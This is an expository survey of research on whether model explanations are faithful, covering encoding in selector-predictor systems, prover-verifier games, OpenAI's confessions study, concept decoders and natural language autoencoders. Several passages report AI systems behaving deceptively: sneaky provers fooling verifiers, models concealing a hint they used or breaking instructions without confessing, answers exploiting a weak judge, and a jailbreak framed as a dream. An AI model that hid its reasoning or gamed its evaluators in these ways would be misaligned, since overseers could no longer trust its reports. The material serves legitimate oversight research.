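People also have to work out what each attribute means, so FLINT shows them the training images that activate it most, together with versions altered to exaggerate whatever it responds to. In a survey, 20 people judged whether written descriptions of ten attributes matched these images. Four of the descriptions were deliberately wrong. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and disagreed with the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. At least 16 had a master's degree or higher in a technical field, so other users might do worse. The survey tested only whether people could recognise the patterns, not whether the patterns affected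 the predictor's answers.

### How much joint training adds

The networks in these experiments were small and are now far from the state of the art, but comparing them is still informative. The table gives percentages on test images. For the last column, the team first trained f alone, then kept it fixed while training g.

| Data set | Accuracy of f, trained alone | Accuracy of f, trained with g | Accuracy of g | Fidelity, trained together | Fidelity, f kept fixed |
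|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Training f with an explainer barely reduced f's accuracy, but it clearly improved fidelity only on CIFAR-10. In that comparison, the version with f fixed also gave output fidelity half as much weight. On FashionMNIST, fidelity was higher when f was fixed. Most of FLINT's fidelity therefore seems to come from the explainer's access to f's hidden layers, rather than from changing f to suit the explainer. LIME, which uses only f's outputs, had a fidelity of 31.5% on CIFAR-10.

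Fidelity also depends heavily on which layer g takes as input. On QuickDraw, it was 78.0% with the 9th convolutional layer and 96.0% with the 16th, which is close to the output. But near the output, the attributes can become near-copies of the classes, with one attribute per class. An explanation that an image is a cat because the "cat" attribute is active would have excellent fidelity but wouldn't help anyone understand the prediction.

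Fidelity was lower with more classes. On photographs of 200 bird species, f's accuracy was 71.3% when trained alone and 71.0% when trained with an explainer, but g predicted a different species from f for one photograph in five. Such disagreements can be useful warnings, since they may point to unusual inputs. In QuickDraw, f correctly classified three sketches of apples even though g's top three predictions did not include "apple", and none of these sketches looked much like an apple. However, a person might most want an explanation in these cases, and g did not provide one.

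### If the explainer made the decisions

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, because f and g share features only up to the layers that g reads. After that, f continues through its own remaining layers, while g uses its attributes and linear classifier, so the two can reach the same answer for different reasons. Scrambling the attributes lowered g's accuracy by 74 to 88 percentage points, but this shows only that g depends on the attributes.

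The team point out that anyone who puts faithfulness first could use g for the final predictions. The explanation would then describe the last steps of the model that produced the answer, and f would only supply useful hidden layers. Based on the table, accuracy would fall by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on FashionMNIST. This would also end the separation of prediction from explanation, since the same model would do both.

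Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing had already designed such a system in *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017). To predict whether a household is poor, a network takes a satellite image of the area and produces the weights of a linear formula. The formula serves as the explanation, and it can't conflict with the prediction because it computes the prediction itself, from survey data about the household. But people still can't follow how the network turned the image into those weights, so only the final step is interpretable.

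### Two outputs from one network

Another design uses a single network for both tasks and separates them only at the end. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output both an answer and a small set of input features that is enough to keep the answer the same. They built this into training because finding the smallest such set after training is computationally intractable in general.

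The network gives each pixel or word a score between 0 and 1, and those that score at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, the program keeps the features in S, changes the others and runs the network again. The loss is

L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_faith is low when the second answer matches the first. L_card is the sum of the scores, and minimizing it keeps S small. Without L_card, the network could select everything.

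On images, the team mainly tested whether S was enough to preserve the answer when an attack changed the other pixels slightly:

| Data set | Share of the image in S | Answer preserved | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

The explanations took a fraction of a millisecond, while the post hoc methods took about two to four minutes for each ImageNet photograph. But accuracy on ImageNet dropped substantially, and about one explanation in five failed the test.

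Whether a set of pixels counts as a sufficient reason depends heavily on what happens to the rest of the image. The MNIST result doesn't mean that 1.42% of the pixels are enough to recognise a digit, because the attack could change each of the other pixel values by only 0.12, which left most of the original picture in place. When the team replaced all the other pixels with zeros instead, the network needed 23.69% of the image, and its accuracy fell by 1.26 points.

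Bassan and colleagues call the share of preserved answers "faithfulness", and their networks scored higher than post hoc methods in most comparisons. However, the post hoc methods explained ordinary networks, which had not been trained on altered images. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better tolerance of alterations rather than a better choice of pixels. A network could also encode its answer in the choice of pixels and recover it on the second run.

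### Whether both outputs use the same parts

Two outputs that share hidden layers might still depend on different parts of those layers. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) checked this in vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and process them in layers, each with several *attention heads* that combine information from different patches. The team trained two networks to classify images and to score how much each patch contributed to the answer. For the smaller network, they took the target scores from SHAP.

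The team estimated how much setting each head's output to zero would change the classification loss and the explanation loss, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of estimates. A correlation near 1 means that the heads that matter most for classifying also matter most for explaining.

Averaged over ten data sets, the correlation was 0.49 in the smaller network (144 heads) and 0.90 in the larger one (384 heads). In the smaller network, it was between 0.90 and 0.98 within each of the first six layers, then fell to 0.43 in the twelfth and last layer. The larger network had a similar pattern, so the two tasks seem to share their early processing and separate near the end. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the larger network learned from explanations calculated from classification gradients, which may have increased the overlap.

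The same heads can matter for both outputs even when one doesn't help explain the other, so high overlap is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The correlation was about as high in networks trained only to classify, at 0.54 for the smaller one and 0.90 for the larger. Yet before the smaller network learned to explain, its patch scores were useless as explanations, and their rank correlation with the SHAP scores was about −0.15.

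In a more direct test, Yoshikawa and colleagues took the weight changes that explanation training had produced on ImageNet and added them to classifiers for ten other data sets, which lowered average accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.1%. They then masked patches in the order of importance given by each classifier's own explanations, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. Across four measures and ten data sets, these explanations did better than a random order in all 40 comparisons and matched or beat SHAP in 36, so the patches they ranked as important did affect the classifiers' answers. Masking any patches can disturb a network, but the comparison with random orders at least partly controls for this.

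## Explanations that give away the answer

The networks of Bassan and colleagues process the whole image before they output a set of important pixels, so the answer may depend on pixels outside that set. A stricter design prevents this by running two models in sequence. A *selector* reads the whole input and picks a small part of it, and a *predictor* computes the answer from that part alone. For a film review, the selector might give the predictor only the words "dull" and "overlong", and the predictor would judge from those two words whether the review is positive. The selected words serve as the explanation.

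With LIME, someone has to check whether the highlighted words affected the output. Here the predictor receives only the selected words, so the explanation seems faithful by construction. This method is also much faster than LIME, because the selector runs only once per input. But Madsen and colleagues warn that many designs meant to guarantee faithfulness were later found not to.

The usual training procedure adjusts both models together to maximise the average of

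log q(y | x_S) − λ·|S|

S is the selection, x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y. A penalty of λ for each selected feature keeps explanations short. The INVASE system works this way, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance.

### A code in the choice of pixels

Suppose such a system has to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. The selector recognises the digit, then passes on the pixel in the top left corner for a 3 or the top right corner for an 8. Both pixels are blank in every image, so their values carry no information. But the predictor also receives their positions, and during joint training it can learn that top left means 3 and top right means 8. The system is then perfectly accurate, even though the pixel it gives as an explanation is blank.

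This is *encoding*, in which an explainer hides the answer in the form of its explanation. The predictor uses only the selection, but the selector has already classified the image, and the explanation doesn't show how it did so.

The training objective favours the code. Selecting 20 pixels along the strokes of the digit adds a penalty of 20λ, while selecting the corner pixel adds only λ and allows at least as good a prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best-scoring system selects at most one feature. The proof relies on counting the selections that can encode a label. In an image of 784 pixels, the selector can pick one pixel or none in 785 ways, and ten of these are enough to encode the ten digits.

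L2X came close to this in practice. With a single pixel per image, it classified the ten digits with 96.0% accuracy.

Encoding is harder to notice when the selected features are relevant. In an example from the same paper, doctors want to predict which patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test shows abnormal troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan is the best guide. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass only the scan or only the X-ray to the predictor, which can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The explanation would then show a doctor a relevant image but omit the blood test that made it relevant. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours leaving out *switch features* like troponin, which determine which other features matter.

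### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, keeps the predictor from learning the selector's code. For every training example, the program flips a fair coin for each feature to decide whether to mask it, and trains the predictor on what remains. The two models have separate objectives:

- The predictor maximises the average of log q(y | x_R), where R is a random selection.
- The selector maximises the average of log q(y | x_S) − λ·|S|, where S is its own selection.

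The coin flips are independent of the digit, so the top left corner is visible in 3s as often as in 8s. A predictor that receives only this blank pixel can do no better than give each digit a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. The selector can lower that loss only by choosing pixels whose values help distinguish a 3 from an 8, such as those on the left side, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open.

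EVAL-X uses the same idea to test explanations from any method. Researchers train a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs and measure how accurately it predicts the label from the explanations. If a system's own predictor does well on its selections but the evaluator does badly, the selections probably encode the answer.

The table shows the results for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses the optimisation method of REAL-X but trains both models jointly.

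| System | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

With the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was close to chance, which is about 10%. BASE-X also scored low, which suggests that joint training caused the problem rather than the optimisation method.

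The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor has the same training objective as the evaluator. The evaluator was also trained on images with about half of the 784 pixels visible and almost never on images with only a few, so some of the low scores may be due to unfamiliar inputs. REAL-X also loses 7 points, probably because its selector adapted to the quirks of its own predictor.

Other evidence doesn't depend on EVAL-X. On three artificial data sets with a known switch feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained systems selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's. Two radiologists also ranked the four systems' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart.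 REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29.

Lee and colleagues trained a predictor to suit its explainers in order to make the explanations more accurate. In a select-then-predict system, that kind of adaptation can let the selector encode the answer in its choice of features, and training the two models separately protects against this. They can still train at the same time, as in REAL-X, provided the predictor never learns from the selector's choices.

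### Codes between an explainer and a listener

Codes can also develop when the explainer describes a separate classifier. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated explanation as communication, in which an explainer sends a few words from a text to a listener that guesses the classifier's answer. The share of correct guesses measures how well the explanation worked. If the explainer and the listener train together, they can reach a high score with a trivial code. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of an explainer that sends a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one.

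To keep the explainer from passing the answer in code, Treviso and Martins banned very common words from the messages and gave the explainer the classifier's answer only some of the time, 20% by the end of training. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal numbers. They then tested the messages on people, who had not taken part in the training and so could not have learned a code.

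On film reviews, the machine listener recovered the classifier's answer 98.5% of the time and people 96.8%, from fewer than three words on average. On the other task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the machine listener scored 93.5% and people only 58.0%. People scored higher, between 65.8% and 72.5%, with three other explainers of the same classifier, none of which had trained with a listener.

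Treviso and Martins concluded only that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. A code that survived the precautions would explain the gap, but so might the machine listener's training on many examples, which people did not have.

### Adding an opponent

Another remedy keeps joint training but adds a second selector meant to mislead the predictor. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls the predictor Arthur, the helpful selector Merlin and the misleading one Morgana. Arthur isn't told which selector picked the features he receives, and he may answer "don't know".

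Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could use a code, showing sea for every boat and sky for every island. But then Morgana could show Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he would answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" whenever he receives only sea or sky. Merlin then has to show him part of the boat or the island itself.

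This method can also put a lower limit on how much the selected features reveal. The *precision* of a feature is the chance that another input containing it belongs to the same class. With two classes,

average information ≥ H(class) − H_b(average precision)

where H(class) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand, and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the classes are equally common, H(class) is 1 bit. An average precision of 95% then guarantees at least 0.71 bits. Sea and sky have a precision of 50%, which guarantees nothing.

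Researchers usually can't measure precision directly, so they infer it from how rarely Arthur fails, which can mislead them. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish to signal the first class and a fruit to signal the second. This fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only on those two. Yet each fish appears in one picture from each class, so its precision is 50%.

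Wäldchen and colleagues therefore include a correction for features that are concentrated in a few inputs of one class and spread across many of the other. The correction is hard to calculate for complex data, and the guarantee also depends on how well Morgana finds misleading features. They tested the method on two small data sets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on it by using encodings of concepts as the features.

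### How REAL-X has held up

REAL-X still does well at finding switch features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested it on artificial data with a switch feature that was positive half the time. REAL-X identified the feature as important in every case, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. The paper's analysis predicts a rate near 50% for a system that encodes. INVASE replaces masked features with zero, so its predictor can learn to treat a zero as "positive". The selector then needs to show the feature only when it is negative.

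REAL-X's weakness is that its predictor has to learn to work with any selection of features, and even 11 features allow 2,048 selections. On credit card data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels, REAL-X was worse than INVASE at recovering the relevant features in five of six settings, even though INVASE can encode the prediction in its selection.

Ellinson and colleagues' own system, Hide&Seek, did better than REAL-X in all six. It trains both models together, but instead of masking a feature x with a fixed value, it mixes in a random one:

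z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

Here m is the selector's score for the feature, between 0 and 1, and x̂ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes in the data. The predictor receives z, in which hidden features are hard to distinguish from visible ones, so the pattern of hidden features is hard to use as a code for the answer. This adds to the protection from separate training, but it is incomplete because independent draws can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data, and a predictor could learn to recognise them. In tests with correlated features, Hide&Seek still found the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time.

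A more serious problem for REAL-X appears when explanations have to be very short. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if the selector's choice of features carries information about the label that the features' values do not:

P(y | values of S, selector chose S) ≠ P(y | values of S)

For the 3s and 8s, the probability of a 3 is 50% given only that the top left pixel is blank, but 100% given that the selector chose that pixel.

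One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0, so c is a switch feature. EVAL-X, measured here as the evaluator's average loss, ranks three explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Loss |
|---|---|
| c, together with whichever of a and b matters | 0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | 0.44 |
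| Always a | 0.61 |

The explanation with the lowest loss does not encode, but it needs two inputs. The best explanation with one input does encode, because it uses c to choose between a and b without showing c. REAL-X also favoured encoding when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a similar simulation. On at least 80% of inputs, its explanations used the switch feature without showing it. They also tested REAL-X on images in which the colour of one part determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Limited to one part of each image, REAL-X always showed the relevant animal and never the colour.

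This can happen without a fixed limit. In the three-input example, showing c lowers the loss by only 0.12, so with λ at 0.2 the selector would do better to leave it out. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a private code, but its explanations can still leave out the reason a feature matters.

Puli and colleagues' test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information carried by the choice of features. In the image task, where higher scores are better, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an explanation that hid the colour and −0.61 to a non-encoding one that always showed the same part. STRIPE-X reversed the order by lowering the first score to −0.87 and leaving the second at −0.61. But the penalty is estimated using trained models, and errors in those models can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

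Hsia and colleagues found another way to get a good EVAL-X score. For each film review, they highlighted the words most typical of the classifier's answer in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. With 100 words highlighted, the evaluator was right 92.4% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. These words are real evidence about a review, so the score is not simply a mistake, but EVAL-X measures whether they predict the label, not whether the classifier relied on them.

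Encoding can occur without training a selector and a predictor together. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for a film. A final sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model whether the reviewer liked the film and told it to list every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

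## Separate explainers for language models

A model's explanation of its own answers can be incomplete, as Llama 3's was, but a separate explainer doesn't depend on that explanation. Some separate explainers rewrite a model's answer so that people can check it. Others take the model's *activations*, the numbers that its hidden layers compute, as input and describe in words what those numbers represent.

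### Correct answers that are hard to check

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which scores each output and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They scored outputs only on whether the final answer was correct.

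The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The team wanted solutions to stay *legible*, meaning clear enough that a reader would spot any error. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the reader, in a *prover-verifier game* with three roles:

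- The verifier, the small model, estimates whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover, a much larger model, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly.
- The sneaky prover, which is the same large model with a different prompt, earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.

In each round, the verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions that the provers wrote earlier, and the provers then train against the new verifier. The roles are much like those of Arthur, Merlin and Morgana, except that the verifier judges whole solutions instead of classifying an input. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*). The verifier should also reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write (*soundness*).

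The method worked reasonably well. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the model's solutions before training and correct more often, even though people did not judge legibility during training. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, which had taken a ten-thousandth as much computing power to build as the prover. With a verifier that had taken as much as the prover, the solutions were accurate but not very legible.

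The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracies at 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. They thought they might have overestimated it, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to show that it was right. They suggested training a second model to turn the first one's reasoning into a justification that people can follow. Developers would then not need to reward the first model for how its reasoning looks. Such rewards may teach a model to hide its intentions.

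### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this with small models:

1. They trained a *solver*, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, to reach correct final answers. Then they kept it fixed and collected 16 of its solutions to each problem.
2. They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion weights to estimate the probability that a solution's final answer is correct.
3. They trained a *translator* in two roles. The faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution and has to keep its answer. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, and has to argue for a different one.
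4. They added the new translations to the verifier's training data and repeated steps 2 and 3.

In step 3, the program generates four translations at a time and rescales the verifier's scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A translation earns −2 if it breaks the rule for its role or if its score is no better than average. Otherwise, a sneaky translation earns its rescaled score. A faithful one earns its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

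For example, suppose four faithful translations all keep the solver's answer, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3. The rescaled scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the solver was right, the rewards are 1.34, 0.45, −2 and −2, so training favours the most convincing translation. If the solver was wrong, the rewards are −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2. The second translation then gets the highest reward, so training discourages the translator from making the strongest possible case for a wrong answer.

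The paper's theorem is about an idealised game in which the faithful translator gains by convincing the verifier even when the solver is wrong. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the translators then respond as well as they can. At an equilibrium, none of them can gain by changing strategy. The theorem shows that equilibria correspond exactly to three conditions:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
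- The verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
- The verifier fully rejects any text whose answer is wrong.

The proof starts from the fact that a perfect verifier would have zero loss. Since the verifier moves first, it will choose some strategy with zero loss. If a wrong solution could still convince it, the sneaky translator would use that solution and the loss would not be zero. A faithful translator that changed an answer could always get a higher reward by keeping the original answer.

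The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also defines "correct" by the final answer alone. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet the last two conditions by comparing answers alone, however badly written the translation was. Legibility therefore depends on using a verifier too weak to do this. That may be part of why Kirchner and colleagues got poor legibility with a large verifier, although they suspected the cause was that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself.

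Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell by about one problem. Dividing the work between a solver and a translator therefore removed the legibility tax on this test.

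However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. A single model that could reason privately before writing its proof might recover much of the lost accuracy without a translator.

It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. Without such a test, the accuracy figure means little, because a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%. The models were small and the problems easy, so the result may not hold for the long, difficult arguments that people most need help with.

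### Justifying an answer or reporting a process

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is fidelity rather than faithfulness.

Suppose the solver has to work out how many apples are in 2 bags of 2. It wrongly adds the numbers and gets 4, and the translator writes "2 × 2 = 4". The answers match, the proof is valid and the verifier accepts it. But the reader doesn't learn that the solver adds when it should multiply, so that it would answer 5 for 3 bags of 2. The reward doesn't discourage the translator from correcting the solver's reasoning in this way, and the verifier may well be more likely to accept the corrected version.

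A translation of this kind justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that legibility lets people verify a solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned, and that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. This is a good argument in mathematics, since a valid proof remains valid no matter how someone found it.

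The argument is weaker for decisions that nobody can verify from the justification alone. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, a translator could find a respectable reason in the same file. The applicant would then not get the real reason, which Fleisher holds that people are owed, and anyone trying to predict the model's next decision would be misled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation seems sensible, whether it helps its reader and whether it reflects the model's computation. A verifier's approval is evidence that an explanation seems sensible and perhaps that it helps its reader, but not that it reflects the model's computation.

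Anyone who wants to know more about the process can still read the solver's original chain of thought, but that can also be incomplete. Earlier studies found that models used hints in a prompt without mentioning them.

OpenAI has tried to get more honest reports from a single model by rewarding its answers and its reports separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its normal answer and then, on request, a "confession" listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a violation. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in a fifth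 of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of the time that it misbehaved. In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both outputs. The answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate. Most missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or from errors the model hadn't noticed, which a confession can't reveal. A confession also covers only whether the model followed its instructions, not how it arrived at its answer.

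### Predictive Concept Decoders

An explainer needs information from inside the model to report a process that the model's output doesn't describe. In *LatentQA*, an earlier method, a language model receives another model's activations as input and learns to answer questions about them. Its answers are easy to read, but people can't tell which part of the activations an answer depends on.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by forcing the information through a narrow channel. The predictor in their experiments was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The explainer has two parts:

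- The *encoder* takes the 4,096 numbers that the predictor's 15th layer computes for each token (a word or part of one). It compares them with 32,768 learned patterns, keeps the 16 that match best and discards the rest.
- The *decoder*, a copy of the predictor with some additional trained weights, receives only those 16 patterns per token and a question, such as whether the predictor thinks the user is married.

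In symbols, the decoder receives

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W_enc, W_emb and b are learned. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many different questions.

Huang and colleagues call them concepts, although the patterns have no names until after training. An automated system then finds the passages in which each pattern is most active and describes what those passages have in common.

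Training needs no labels at first. The predictor runs on the first 32 tokens of a 48-token piece of web text. The encoder compresses the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the patterns fell out of use, so the team added a loss term that moves unused patterns closer to the current activations. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the predictor's assumptions about a user.

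On questions about users' age and gender, which the team had kept out of this training, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA. The channel therefore cost little accuracy there. Other tests gave more varied results:

- *Jailbreaks.* These are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action half the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 patterns had left out important information.
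- *Secret hints.* The predictor had to find a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt gave the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the team asked the predictor whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, and did best without the channel.
- *Injected concepts.* The team changed the activations to represent one of 58 ideas, such as denim. The decoder named the idea more often than LatentQA or the predictor did.

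The channel also lets people investigate surprising answers. When the predictor refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active patterns had a description that included legal contexts. This is weak support, because the description also included full stops, so the pattern could be active in almost any text. The evidence is better for a case in which the predictor judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and patterns related to dates were active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had corrected the same error by suppressing neurons that respond to dates.

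Even if a pattern is active, the decoder might not have used it. The encoder and decoder also train together, so a pattern may give the decoder information that the pattern's description leaves out, which would be a form of encoding. More training may not solve these problems, since the patterns became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens. Steinhardt (2025) is more optimistic in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He argues that researchers should train explainers on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internal structure, because such explainers can improve with more data and computing power. He values short lists of patterns mainly because people can inspect them.

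### Natural language autoencoders

The most prominent successor replaces the patterns with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a predictor at Anthropic. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector, h, and writes a short description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and has to reproduce the vector. Together they minimise the average of

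‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description allows a more accurate reconstruction. If always guessing the average vector gives an error of 1 and the pair's error is 0.3, the two together explain 70% of the variance. On three Claude models, the variance explained was between 60% and 80%.

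This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, which is another case of encoding. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their points. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse.

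Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In a more controlled test, researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an autoencoder could find the cause without searching the model's training data, a result the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools.

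The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training objective makes this possible. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. The team's own results support this. Deleting a false but relevant claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so a false statement can help identify an activation.

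*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference by using a published autoencoder's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The reconstructor scored the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this could be chance. The test covered a single autoencoder and only claims about the text, which people could check. Claims about the model's plans or beliefs are harder to check, and nobody knows whether the descriptions do any better on those.

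More training does not always help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance improved on all their tests during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, it declined on some tests even though the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

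### Telling a reading from a guess

Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model has just processed. An explainer can therefore recover the text and answer questions from it, as any careful reader could, without detecting anything about the model's own processing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this *text inversion* in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

In the secret-hint test of Huang and colleagues, the prompt contained the words "top-secret shortcut", and some of the decoder's answers repeated them. The decoder may therefore have detected that the prompt contained a hint, rather than that the predictor used it.

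Bazzani and Mossing designed a harder version of the test. Every prompt marked a wrong answer as correct, and they looked only at questions that the predictor, Qwen3-8B, got wrong. Some of these errors disappeared when they removed the mark, and others did not. An explainer therefore has to detect whether the mark changed the answer, rather than just whether it is present. On this test, neither training beyond the first 100 rounds nor a better design helped much. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

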